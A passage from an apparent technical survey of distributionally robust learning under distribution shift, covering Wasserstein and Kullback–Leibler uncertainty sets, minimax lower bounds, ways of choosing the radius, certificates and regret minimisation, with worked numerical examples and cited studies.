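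Robust training misses x = 0.8 because it guards against the target at 0.5, where every model has a loss of at least 0.5. There x = 0.8 has a loss of 0.6, so x = 1 is the better choice for minimizing the worst loss. Robust satisficing finds x = 0.8 only because the tolerance is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.5 it would pick x = 0.5, which has an excess of 0.5 even if nothing shifts.

### Errors that no method can avoid

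A lower bound for all methods needs at least two possible targets, as in the impossibility proofs. Suppose the source has all its mass at 0, the target has all its mass at either ρ or −ρ, and the class contains two models with losses 1 + z and 1 − z. Each model is the best choice for one target and has an excess loss of 2ρ on the other. The learner sees the same source in both cases, so its excess loss averages ρ over the two targets and is at least ρ on one of them. Multiplying both losses by L changes this bound to Lρ. More source data can't help, because the learner already knows the source exactly.

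Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, prove a lower bound of this kind for a harder setting. To get from the target to the source, all the data may move by ρ on average, and a fraction ε may then be replaced by anything. Outliers can force an ordinary Wasserstein ball to be much larger. If 1% of the records are 1,000 units from where they should be, they alone can put the source about 10 units from the target, and the ball then needs a radius of about 10.

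Their method measures distance after discarding the fraction ε of the mass that is most expensive to move. It also restricts the ball to distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. Without this restriction, the adversary could put the discarded mass arbitrarily far away. For data in d dimensions, the excess of the resulting model is at most a constant times

L*·(ρ + √(dε)),

where L* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss of the target's best model. Without outliers, the bound is simply 2L*ρ. Unlike the bounds of Li and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the steepest model in the class. In the example with the steep and the flat model, the flat model is the best one for a target at 0.05, so L* is 0 and robust training has no excess there. ERM has an excess of 0.4.

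Nietert and colleagues show that this rate is the best possible for Lipschitz losses. For any L, there is a family of regression problems on which every decision rule, even one chosen with full knowledge of the source distribution, has an excess of at least a constant times L·(ρ + √(dε)) for some source and target. With 100 dimensions and 1% outliers, √(dε) is 1, ten times as large as a shift of ρ = 0.1. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the inputs and labels, k replaces d in both the upper and the lower bound, so for k = 1 the outlier term in this example falls to 0.1, the same size as the shift. A finite sample adds a term of order √d·n^(−1/d) in the general case, and only this term shrinks with more data.

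*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) studies the same mixture of small shifts and outliers for simpler tasks such as estimating a mean. It shows that polynomial-time algorithms can reach the smallest possible error, so the limit for these tasks comes from missing information rather than limited computing power.

### Squared losses: the cost of a shift grows with its square

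With a squared loss, a model close to the best one has very little excess expected loss. Suppose the model predicts one fixed vector for every case and its loss is the squared distance to the truth. The best prediction is the target's mean, and the excess is the squared distance from that mean. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, find the exact minimax excess for this problem when the data have p coordinates, the average variance per coordinate is at most σ², and the type-2 Wasserstein shift is at most ρ.

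If the shift moves every data point by the same vector, the minimax excess is ρ² + pσ²/n. If an adversary can coordinate the movements of different data points, it is

(ρ + σ√(p/n))².

The coordinated adversary causes more error because it can push the data in whichever direction the sample mean is already wrong. With p = 10, σ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and 1,000 examples, the excess is 0.05 for the common shift and 0.09 for the coordinated one. Both fall toward ρ² = 0.04 as the sample grows. They can't fall below that because the target's mean may lie a distance ρ from the source's mean on either side.

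The sample mean attains both values exactly for every ρ, so knowing the radius does not help the learner here. Chao and Dobriban prove the same for linear regression with known inputs and shifted labels, where ordinary least squares attains a squared prediction error of (ρ + σ√(p/n))². A learner who wants to estimate the whole target distribution also cannot, in general, improve on the source sample. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) notes that this sample is minimax optimal if the only corruption is a Wasserstein shift.

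The best estimator can still depend on the size of the shift. Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose centre is unknown. Without a shift, the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations has a squared error of about 1/(2n²), much smaller than the sample mean's 1/(12n). But the midpoint depends on only two observations, and an adversary can use much of the allowed shift to move them. Chao and Dobriban switch to the sample mean once ρ exceeds roughly 1/n.

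Some quantities are much more sensitive to a shift than a mean is. The probability density at a single point is one of them, because a very short move is enough to bring mass to that point or take it away. Chao and Dobriban's 2023 bounds for this problem left a wide gap. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, describes how he closed it with GPT-5 Pro, which suggested key steps for both the upper and the lower bound. For a density in p dimensions with smoothness s and a type-r shift, the minimax squared error is of order

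max{ n^(−2s/(2s+p)), ρ^(2s/(s+1+p/r)) }.

A standard kernel estimator, which averages over nearby data points, attains this rate. Only the first term depends on the sample size. For s = 1, a type-2 shift and one dimension, the second term is ρ^0.8, or 0.025 for ρ = 0.01, ignoring constants. The earlier bounds placed it only between 0.002 and 0.046. In ten dimensions the second term rises to 0.27, whereas the corresponding term for the mean is 0.0001 in any dimension.

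### Regression when the inputs shift too

Least squares loses its optimality when the inputs can move as well as the labels. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study a learner who knows the source distribution and the radius ρ of a type-2 ball that contains the target. For small ρ, the smallest excess that any method can guarantee is about κρ². With one input, one label and no intercept,

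κ = 1 + (slope)² + (mean squared residual)/(mean squared input).

If the slope is 2 and the other two quantities are 1, then κ = 6 and a shift of 0.01 adds about 0.0006 to the error. If the mean squared input is instead 0.01, κ rises to 105 and the same shift adds about 0.01. Inputs that barely vary contain little information about the slope, so a small shift can change the best slope a lot.

The choice of method matters little when the shift is small compared with the spread of the inputs. If ρ² is at most a sixteenth of the smallest mean squared input in any direction, ERM and robust training both achieve an excess error of κρ², up to a constant factor. For larger shifts, ERM's excess error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the target's inputs have a mean square of 0.01 and are unrelated to the labels, which have a mean square of 1. A shift of just over 0.1 can replace every input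 with a thousandth of its label. Least squares then fits the source perfectly with a slope of 1,000, and its excess error on the target is 1,000² × 0.01 = 10,000. The minimax excess error is of order κρ², which is about 1 in this example.

Robust training avoids this failure and attains the minimax rate with a single label, but it can fall short with many. For p inputs and m labels, its largest excess exceeds the minimum by a factor of order √min{p, m} + √(m/κ), which is 15 for 100 inputs, 100 labels and κ = 4. Nietert and Kuhn prove that two other methods attain κρ² up to a constant in every case. One minimises the largest excess over the ball instead of the largest risk, as in the example above, where x = 0.8 did better than x = 1. The other is least squares with a penalty of ρ² times the square of the largest factor by which the model can stretch an input.

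According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), ERM exactly minimises the largest excess at every radius for strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of type 2 or higher. This doesn't contradict the regression example because, as Nietert and Kuhn point out, the 2025 result needs a loss that is quadratic in the model and the data together. The loss for estimating a mean meets this condition, but the squared loss in regression is of fourth degree in the two together, because the model multiplies the input.

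### The same split for generative models

The cost of a shift also remains when the task is to generate data instead of predicting labels. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and for this it needs the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, bound the squared error of an estimated score when the true data distribution may be anywhere in a type-2 ball around the source. Averaged over noise levels from time t₀ to time T, the error of their estimator is of order

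1/(n·(T − t₀)·t₀^(d/2)) + ρ²/(t₀·(T − t₀)).

They prove that no estimator can avoid the second term, up to a constant, when t₀ is small and ρ is at most √t₀. The term grows as t₀ approaches zero because two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance while their densities oscillate differently, and only added noise smooths out these oscillations. The estimator can be computed without knowing ρ.

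These formulas also show when more source data stops being worthwhile, which is about when the sampling term has shrunk to the size of the shift term. For ρ = 0.05 in two dimensions, ignoring constants, this happens at 400 examples. In ten dimensions with t₀ = 0.005, it takes about 6 × 10^11. If the ten-dimensional source data lie on an unknown plane, Luo and colleagues show that the sampling term depends on the plane's two dimensions instead of ten, while the shift term stays the same. The number of examples then returns to around 400.

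## Can anyone know how large the uncertainty set must be?

Every guarantee above for a shifted target needs either the distance from source to target or a radius at least that large. Samples of inputs from both domains show roughly how far apart the inputs are, though the estimate is poor in high dimensions. Any further information about the distance has to come from target labels, earlier shifts of the same kind, or an assumption.

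### Measuring the distance between the inputs

The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is the Wasserstein distance between the two samples. Its average is never below the true distance but can be far above it. Suppose the source and target inputs are both spread evenly over the same cube with sides of length 1, so the true distance is 0. With 10,000 inputs from each domain, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.004 in one dimension. In ten dimensions it averages at least 0.33, because the nearest target point is typically that far from a source point. Reducing that average to 0.1 would take at least 1.5 billion inputs from each domain.

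This sampling effect is hard to subtract because its size depends on the unknown distributions. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019) prove in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* that no correction helps much in the worst case. The error of the plug-in estimate shrinks like n^(−1/d) in high dimensions. For any other estimator, there is a pair of distributions on the cube for which the average error is at least a constant times (n log n)^(−1/d). With 10,000 inputs, (n log n)^(−1/d) is 0.32 in ten dimensions and 0.89 in 100, compared with 0.40 and 0.91 for n^(−1/d).

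The estimate can be much better if the domains differ in only a few directions. For example, a new scanner might change only an image's overall brightness, with brightness independent of everything else. Niles-Weed and Rigollet project both samples onto every subspace with as many dimensions as there are differing directions, and take the largest distance. If the domains differ along one direction and their distributions have light tails, the error is of order √(d·log(n)/n). Ignoring constants, about 120,000 inputs reduce this to 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

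Nobody knows how to search all the projections efficiently. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that the number of queries grows exponentially with the dimension for algorithms that access the data only through estimated averages. They conjecture that every fast estimator has the same difficulty.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only the distance between the input distributions. As shown earlier, the distance between the joint distributions can be larger by up to the label cost κ, so the measured distance is a minimum for the radius. A developer with labelled target data could estimate the joint distance too, at the same slow rate, but counting the model's mistakes on that data is easier.

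### What a radius chosen from source data covers

The usual rules for choosing the radius use source data alone. One of them is Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's containment rule, described earlier. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, gives the formula for a large enough sample:

ρ = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂·n))^(1/max{d, 2}).

Here β is the accepted probability that the ball does not contain the source distribution, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how fast the distribution's tails decay. The rule assumes independent draws and does not involve the target distribution.

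Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's profile method, as Li and colleagues describe it, only requires the ball to contain some distribution with the same best model as the source distribution, not the source distribution itself. Suppose the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, so the best model is the mean. Shifting every example by the same amount until the sample mean equals the true source mean produces a suitable distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 examples, the required shift is at most 0.02 with 95% probability, so a radius of 0.02 is enough. The method gives radii of order n^(−1/2) and a confidence interval for the best source model, but no guarantee about the target.

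Cross-validation holds out parts of the source sample and picks the radius whose model does best on them. The held-out examples also come from the source, so a larger radius improves performance on them only if it reduces overfitting. In the earlier example, all the source mass is at 0 and the choice is between a steep model with loss 10|z| and a flat one with loss 0.1. The steep model has no loss on any held-out source example, so cross-validation picks a radius below 0.01, at which robust training returns the steep model. On a target at 0.05, the steep model's loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the flat model.

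A radius chosen to cover only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the shift between source and target does not. Suppose the source is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the target is 0.05 away, and the developer uses a radius of 1/√n. The model's loss has slope 1 and averages 0.10 on the source and 0.15 on the target. The certificate is the training loss plus the radius. With 100 examples, the radius is 0.1 and the sample is typically about 0.03 from the source, so the ball contains the target and the certificate, about 0.20, correctly bounds the target loss. With 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.01, the target lies well outside the ball, and the certificate is about 0.11, which is below the target loss.

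According to Li and colleagues, most existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, so robust training protects against overfitting rather than large shifts. A developer can increase the sampling radius to allow for the shift, but source data don't show how large the increase should be.

### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

Li and colleagues also examine what a developer can do with partial knowledge of the shift, comparing robust training with robust satisficing. Robust satisficing accepts a slightly higher training loss so that the loss grows more slowly as the data shift. For the theoretical comparison, they use upper bounds on each method's excess target loss, so the method with the smaller bound may not have the smaller loss.

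Suppose first that the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust training uses this size as its radius. Robust satisficing uses it to set the acceptable loss to the worst loss the ERM model could have at that distance. The bounds for the two methods then include the same penalty for robustness, up to sampling error. The bound for robust training has no further shift term because the ball contains the target, but the bound for satisficing adds k times the distance, where k is the growth rate that satisficing achieves. If k = 0.5 and the shift is 0.1, the bound for robust training is lower by 0.05.

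A developer may instead know the direction of the shift, such as rising demand, but have to guess its size. Robust training then uses the distance to the guessed target distribution as its radius, and satisficing accepts the loss that the ERM model would have on that distribution. Robust training has to account for the worst distribution at that distance in any direction, while satisficing accounts only for the guessed one. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guess is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true size, where L is again the steepest slope in the class. If k/L = 0.4, this holds for any guess up to 60% of the true size.

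If the guess is large enough for the ball to cover the target, robust training has no shift term but a higher penalty, and either method may have the better bound. If the known direction is also the worst one for the model, the two penalties are equal, and robust training has the better bound unless the guess is far too small.

Li and colleagues simulated a standard newsvendor problem, in which a shop must stock two products before it knows the demand. Demand for each product is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. Each leftover unit costs 1, and each missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The shop has room for 105 units in total. The shifts change only the mean demand, and the uncertainty set contains only normal distributions with the original spread.

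That restriction is necessary for the comparison. In an unrestricted type-1 ball, the worst case adds the same amount to the cost of every order, namely the radius times the highest cost per unit. Robust training and ERM would then produce the same order, whatever the radius.

In tests where the size of the shift was known, Li and colleagues drew 500 random directions for each size. Robust training had lower losses overall than satisficing, which did worse than ERM, especially for large shifts. Robust training led to larger stocks of product 2. This increased losses when demand for product 1 rose, but reduced them by more when demand for product 2 rose, because shortages of product 2 cost more.

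When the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16 units, and the guesses of its size ranged from a third of that to four times as much. Li and colleagues drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for product 2 and 50 in which it rose mainly for product 1. In the first group, both robust training and satisficing could beat ERM when the guess was much too small, and satisficing could beat robust training. When the guess was too large, robust training did better than satisficing, though it also got worse as the guess grew. In the second group, robust training with a small guess stayed close to ERM and sometimes improved on it slightly. Larger guesses made both methods worse because the methods protected the wrong product, and satisficing got worse much faster.

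In a second study, ten stores order stock in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit. Once they know the demand, they can move stock between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand is 20 per store, with a standard deviation of about 7. The true shift has length 4 in a known direction of rising demand, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly.

Both robust methods generally cost less than ERM when the guess was too small, and satisficing cost the least when the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large, the outcome depended on the advance price. At 5 per unit, robust training's orders were so large that they left almost no later costs to save, and it cost substantially more than both alternatives. At 20 per unit, its orders were smaller and it could cost less than satisficing, whose orders kept growing with the guess. Satisficing generally had lower 95th-percentile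 costs at all three prices. So knowing the direction of a shift is not enough to choose a method.

### Known averages in the target

A developer may have no individual cases from the target domain but know some averages, such as the mean age of the population the new hospital serves. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general and use such averages to move the centre of the uncertainty set. Among all distributions that match the known averages, they choose as the new centre the one with the smallest relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the source.

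In practice this means reweighting the training examples. Suppose half the source patients are 30 and half are 70, and the target's mean age is known to be between 40 and 45. The smallest reweighting that meets this condition raises the 30-year-olds' weight from 50% to 62.5%, which lowers the mean age from 50 to 45.

The method then takes the worst case over a relative-entropy ball, rather than a Wasserstein ball, around the reweighted sample, restricted to distributions with the right averages. The ball's radius r only has to allow for sampling error. With n training examples, the chance that the certificate is too low falls roughly like e^(−rn). If only finitely many examples are possible, Sutter and colleagues give a bound that holds for every sample size, but it has an extra factor of n + 1 raised to the number of possible examples. With ten possible examples and r = 0.05, that bound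 falls below 5% only after about 1,500 training examples.

The guarantee covers the reweighted source distribution, so it applies to the real target only if the two are the same. Matching their averages doesn't ensure this, because many different distributions have the same averages. In the earlier example where healthy patients at 0 and ill patients at 4 swap labels, the mean input and the share of ill patients don't change, so the method leaves the source as it is. A model that makes no errors on the source then gets every target case wrong.

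Sutter and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients. They trained on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men and assumed they knew, almost exactly, the average of every feature across the whole dataset and the share of patients with the disease. Unlabelled data would not provide that share. At some radii, the model classified about as well as one trained on all the patients. They treat the radius as a matter of the user's tolerance for risk and note that people usually choose it by cross-validation.

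### Learning the radius from earlier shifts

A hospital group that has already moved a model to many hospitals could learn from those cases how large the radius has to be. Guo's method for a series of past tasks uses one model to predict the centre of the ball for each task and another to predict the radius. For a separate set of T past tasks, the developer subtracts each predicted radius from the distance actually needed and sorts the differences from smallest to largest. To get 95% coverage, the developer adds the difference at position 0.95·(T + 1), rounded up, to the next predicted radius.

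With 99 past hospitals, that is the 95th smallest difference. With 19 it is the largest, and with fewer than 19 the method returns an infinite radius. The guarantee requires the past tasks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. It also requires the true distances for the past tasks, or upper bounds on them. For labelled data, those distances depend on labels from every earlier hospital. The 95% is an average over tasks, so it may not hold for a particular kind of hospital.

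In Guo's simulations of the newsvendor problem with one product, the ball around the learned centre contained the true distribution in 95.5% of 25,000 new tasks, compared with 91.1% for a ball around the plain sample with a bootstrap radius. But the average excess loss was higher with the learned centre, at 1.22 compared with 0.68 for the plain sample. Changing the radius around the learned centre did not change this loss, because a type-1 ball adds the same amount to the cost of every order.

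Another experiment tested the method on tasks unlike those used to set the radius. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 tasks in which the ball contained the true distribution. The target was 95%. Guo approximated the Wasserstein distance in this experiment, and in ten cases checked separately, the approximation differed from the exact value by about 25% on average.

| New tasks | Learned centre | Plain sample as centre |
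|---|---|---|
| Within the range of past tasks | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| Below that range | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Above that range | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Predictive model has the wrong form | 19.4 | 68.9 |

A radius can also adapt over time. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt shift, a rule that kept adjusting the radius covered 94.9% of the steps and took 123 observations to recover after the shift, while a fixed rule covered 59.3% and never recovered. This kind of adaptation requires learning how large earlier radii should have been, so it can't protect the first predictions at a new hospital.

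### Reporting results for a range of radii

If no data determine the radius, a developer can compute the certificate for many radii instead of choosing one. For the earlier model with four training points, the certified error is at most 25% up to a radius of 0.025 and at most 50% up to 0.075. Anyone who can accept a 25% error then only has to judge whether the target is within 0.025 of the training data.

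Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, use the radius this way in clinical trials. A trial with few control patients can add some from an older trial, but this may bias the result if the two groups differ. Kimura and Tamano centre the ball on the current trial and assume that the older data lie inside it. A one-unit change in a patient's outcome counts as one unit of transport, so the mean outcomes can differ by at most ρ. If the older patients have weight w in the control average, the bias is at most wρ. They subtract this amount from the estimated benefit of the treatment, then choose w to maximise the test's power (its chance of detecting a real benefit) in the worst case.

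For large trials, this keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level whenever the older data lie in the ball. Kimura and Tamano prove that subtracting any smaller constant would break the guarantee for some distribution in the ball.

They simulated a current trial with 200 patients and an older one with 500, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 2.5%. They measured the distance between the trials, including their outcomes, and set the radius to 1.5 times that distance. They left the theory of radii estimated this way to future work. The table gives the highest false-positive rate and the lowest power, in per cent, over a range of simulated settings.

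| Method | False positives, no shift | Power, no shift | False positives, shifted patients and effects | Power, shifted patients and effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trial only | 2.9 | 40.2 | 2.7 | 32.6 |
| Pool all patients | 2.8 | 89.2 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Wasserstein method | 2.5 | 77.3 | 2.7 | 32.6 |

Kimura and Tamano also applied the method to two real trials in colorectal cancer. Tumours responded in 12.8% of control patients in the current trial and 36.7% of those in the older trial. At a radius of 0, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 patients from the older trial and estimated the treatment's benefit at 6.5 percentage points. At 0.05, it borrowed the equivalent of 12 patients and estimated the benefit at 15.0 points. From 0.10 upwards, it borrowed none and estimated the benefit at 15.6 points, the same as the current trial alone.

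The paper presents the result at radius 0 as a good balance between efficiency and validity, but a radius of 0 assumes that the two control groups have the same distribution. Their observed response rates differ by 23.9 percentage points, so, sampling error aside, the radius must be at least 0.239, far above the point where borrowing stops. Ignoring this difference makes the treatment look less effective here, so it does not raise the risk of a false positive. The difference can be measured only because both trials recorded outcomes, which a hospital with unlabelled scans does not have.

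## When is a valid certificate uninformative?

Suppose a developer knows the right radius, so the ball contains the target and the certificate is valid. The certified error may still be 60% for a model that makes no mistakes on the target. This gap may come from the transport cost, the steepness of the network, the loss that the certificate bounds, or the shape of the ball.

### Distributions that no real process would produce

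The worst case is taken over every distribution in the ball, including ones that no hospital would produce. Suppose a scan has two features, brightness and lesion size, and a model diagnoses from size alone. It classifies every source scan correctly, and every scan is 0.5 away from the threshold in size. A new scanner makes all scans brighter by 0.3 and changes nothing else. With fixed labels, the Wasserstein distance between the two hospitals is 0.3. But a ball of that radius also allows an average shift of 0.3 in lesion size, which is enough to move 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the scans across the threshold. The certificate therefore guarantees only that the error is at most 60%, even though the model makes no errors on the new scans.

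The certified error depends on the transport cost. If the cost weights changes in brightness a tenth as heavily as changes in size, the distance between the hospitals falls to 0.03 and the certified error to 6%. If it rules out changes in size, the certified error is 0%. These lower numbers depend on the assumption that scanners don't alter the apparent size of a lesion. If the new scanner also enlarges lesions slightly, the ball defined by the cost that rules out changes in size doesn't contain the target distribution at any radius.

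The label cost κ has a similar effect, because the adversary can relabel mass at that cost. No model can have a certified error below ρ/κ (or 100%, if that is smaller). For ρ = 0.3, this minimum is 30% when κ = 1 and 75% when κ = 0.4. Raising κ helps only if the two domains have the same share of each label. If the share of ill patients differs by ten percentage points, the radius must be at least 0.1κ to include the target, so the certified error can't fall below 10% for any finite κ. If κ is infinite, no finite radius includes the target.

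Whether a certificate is informative also depends on the type of ball. Le and colleagues tested a classifier with 84.6% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the labels fixed, measured the change to an image by its most altered pixel value, and set the radius to 8/255 of the brightness range. When every image had to stay within that limit, they found changes that reduced accuracy to 55.5%. When only the average change had to stay within it, as in a type-1 ball, they found a distribution on which accuracy was 12.9%. No valid certificate for this classifier over that type-1 ball can therefore guarantee more than 12.9% accuracy.

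### Minimising regret instead of loss

To address this pessimism, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* minimises the largest regret (the excess loss discussed earlier) over the ball instead of the largest expected loss.

The paper illustrates this with a newspaper seller who buys at 0.10 and sells at 2. Source demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the seller allows for a type-2 shift of up to 10. The table gives the order quantity each method computed from 1,000 simulated days, and the lowest and highest expected profit for that quantity over the ball.

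| Method | Order | Lowest profit | Highest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.6 | 167.4 | 206.1 | 6.0 |
| Robust training | 111.5 | 167.6 | 204.5 | 8.8 |
| Regret minimisation | 125.5 | 166.6 | 206.4 | 3.1 |

Robust training orders fewer papers than ERM because profits are lowest when demand is low. Ordering fewer raises the lowest profit by only 0.2 but increases the largest regret from 6.0 to 8.8. An unsold paper costs 0.10 and a missed sale costs 1.90, so guarding against high demand, as the regret method does, makes more sense. ERM also earned more than robust training under most of the normal distributions in the ball.

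Regret minimisation does not produce a better certificate, though. A regret of at most 3.1 means no other order would have earned much more, but the expected profit could still be as low as 166.6.

Minimising the largest regret also often gives nearly the same decision as ERM. If the loss is smooth, ERM has a single solution and some further regularity conditions hold, the gap between the two decisions shrinks faster than the radius. With robust training, the gap from ERM is typically proportional to the radius. Regret minimisation differs more from ERM for losses with kinks and for large balls, but the largest regret is hard to compute in those cases. The paper proves that computing it is NP-hard even for losses that are maxima of linear functions, for which the worst-case loss is tractable. It offers a convex relaxation whose error is at most proportional to the radius.

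### When the network is too steep

The Lipschitz bound R(h, S) + L·W₁(S, T) can exceed 100% even when the Wasserstein ball is correctly specified. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that L becomes extremely large for deep networks.

Suppose a network has ten layers, and each can at most double the distance between two inputs. The simplest bound on L multiplies these factors, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Let the loss be 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the true label, so it cannot exceed 1. If this loss averages 0.02 on the source and the shift is 0.01, the bound on the target loss is 0.02 + 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.26. The bound drops below 1 only for shifts smaller than about 0.00096.

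The product is usually far larger than the true constant, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction as much as they can. If the loss never rises faster than 5 per unit of distance, the same shift adds at most 0.05 and the bound is 7%. But the true constant of a large network is difficult to find, and even that constant is the loss's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any data.

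Kumar and colleagues avoid the constant by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. Take two inputs a distance d apart and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both. The two clouds of noisy inputs overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ, so the network's average accuracy on them can't differ much. The difference is at most

ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. This function is concave, so averaging over all the mass that moves from source to target gives a total loss of accuracy of at most ψ(ε) for a Wasserstein shift of ε. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points. The effective slope is never above 0.4/σ, however steep the network itself is.

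With more noise, the bound falls more slowly as the shift grows, but the source images become harder to classify. The bound is also weak for shifts that affect a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so brightening each of them by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.1. With σ = 0.5, this change lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 73 points, even though most people would hardly notice it.

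### When the certificate bounds a different loss

Developers want to know the error rate, but many certificates bound a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Le and colleagues ask when the worst-case surrogate loss ranks models in the same order as the worst-case error rate. They fix the labels and allow Wasserstein balls of every type.

Their Theorem 1 states that the two rankings agree for every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of models if and only if the surrogate has the form

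loss = b(y) + a · (zero-one loss),

where a is positive and b(y) depends only on the true label. So the loss has to treat all correct predictions for a label alike, and cross-entropy doesn't. It rewards a correct prediction for being more confident, and enough added confidence can outweigh some extra mistakes. For example, with two labels, suppose model A gives the true label a probability of 99% on 95 scans and 40% on another five, while model B gives it 60% on all 100. Model A makes five errors and model B makes none, but their average cross-entropies are 0.06 and 0.51.

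Theorem 2 shows that, for every positive radius, there are a dataset and two models such that the first model's worst-case error is arbitrarily close to 100% and the second's is 0%, yet the first has the lower worst-case surrogate loss. The theorem requires only that, for some label, the lowest surrogate loss on a correct prediction is below the loss on every wrong prediction, and the highest loss on a correct prediction is at least as large as the lowest loss on a wrong one. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss all satisfy this condition.

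To illustrate the theorem, suppose there are ten possible labels but every example has the same one, and each model gives the same output for all inputs, so moving the inputs has no effect. Model A assigns 49% probability to the true label and 51% to one wrong label, so it is always wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Model B assigns 11% to the true label and about 9.9% to each of the others, so it is always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.21.

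A surrogate certificate can still give a valid bound on the error rate. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For model B this bound is 318%, although the model never makes a mistake at any radius.

Le and colleagues also found such reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks when they compared one network with eight others. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network, for balls of type 1, 2 and ∞. They then repeated the comparison using a single unaltered photograph as the dataset, choosing a photograph for each pair of networks. In all eight pairs, the network with the lower cross-entropy misclassified the photograph, while the other had an error of 0%. These figures come from a search for bad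 distributions, so they are lower bounds on the true worst cases. Because the photographs were hand-picked, the results show that reversals happen in real networks but not how often.

A developer who has reliable distances to misclassification can avoid this gap by training with cross-entropy and then certifying the finished model's error rate directly, using the greedy allocation described earlier.

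### Balls of the wrong shape

Many robust training methods use an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of a Wasserstein distance. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions assign to each point.

Kullback–Leibler balls suit changes in the proportions of patient groups, while Wasserstein balls suit small changes in the scans themselves. Suppose the source patients form two equal groups whose scans are 10 units apart. At one new hospital, the scans within each group are the same, but the groups make up 90% and 10% of the patients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source is 0.37, while the Wasserstein distance is 4 because 40% of the mass has to move 10 units. A Wasserstein ball of radius 4 around the source also contains distributions in which every scan has moved by 4. At another hospital, the groups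 are equal, but a new scanner shifts every scan by 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if none of the shifted scans can occur in the source.

A Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data contains only reweighted versions of that data. Under the zero-one loss, the adversary moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the radius and the ordinary training error. The worst-case error never falls when the training error rises, so the model with the fewest training errors also has the lowest worst-case error. In the earlier example with healthy patients at 0 and ill patients at 4, the thresholds at 1 and 2 both have a worst-case error of 0% over such a ball, whereas the threshold at 2 did better over a Wasserstein ball with fixed labels.

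*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) extends this to surrogate losses. According to Le and colleagues, it shows that under suitable assumptions some minimiser of the worst-case surrogate loss also minimises the ordinary classification error on the source. Training over an f-divergence ball can therefore return the ordinary classifier. The result assumes that any scoring function can be chosen, so robust training may still choose a different model than ordinary training when the model class is restricted.

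Birrell and Shen study a combination of the two distances. They first reweight the source and then transport the result to the target. The combined distance is the smallest possible sum of the f-divergence in the first step and the transport distance in the second. A hospital with both the 90–10 mix and the new scanner is at most 0.37 + 0.1 = 0.47 from the source. In training, the adversary both alters examples and gives more weight to those with the highest loss. At any given radius, the combined ball contains the whole f-divergence ball and the whole transport ball, so its certificate is never lower than the certificate for either one.

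### What published certificates guarantee

The main computational difficulty with neural networks is that gradient ascent may miss the worst change to an example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, address this by fixing the penalty γ from the dual formula instead of the radius. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough compared with the loss's curvature, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. A large γ corresponds to a small radius, so the method works only for small to moderate shifts. It also requires smooth activation functions, because finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

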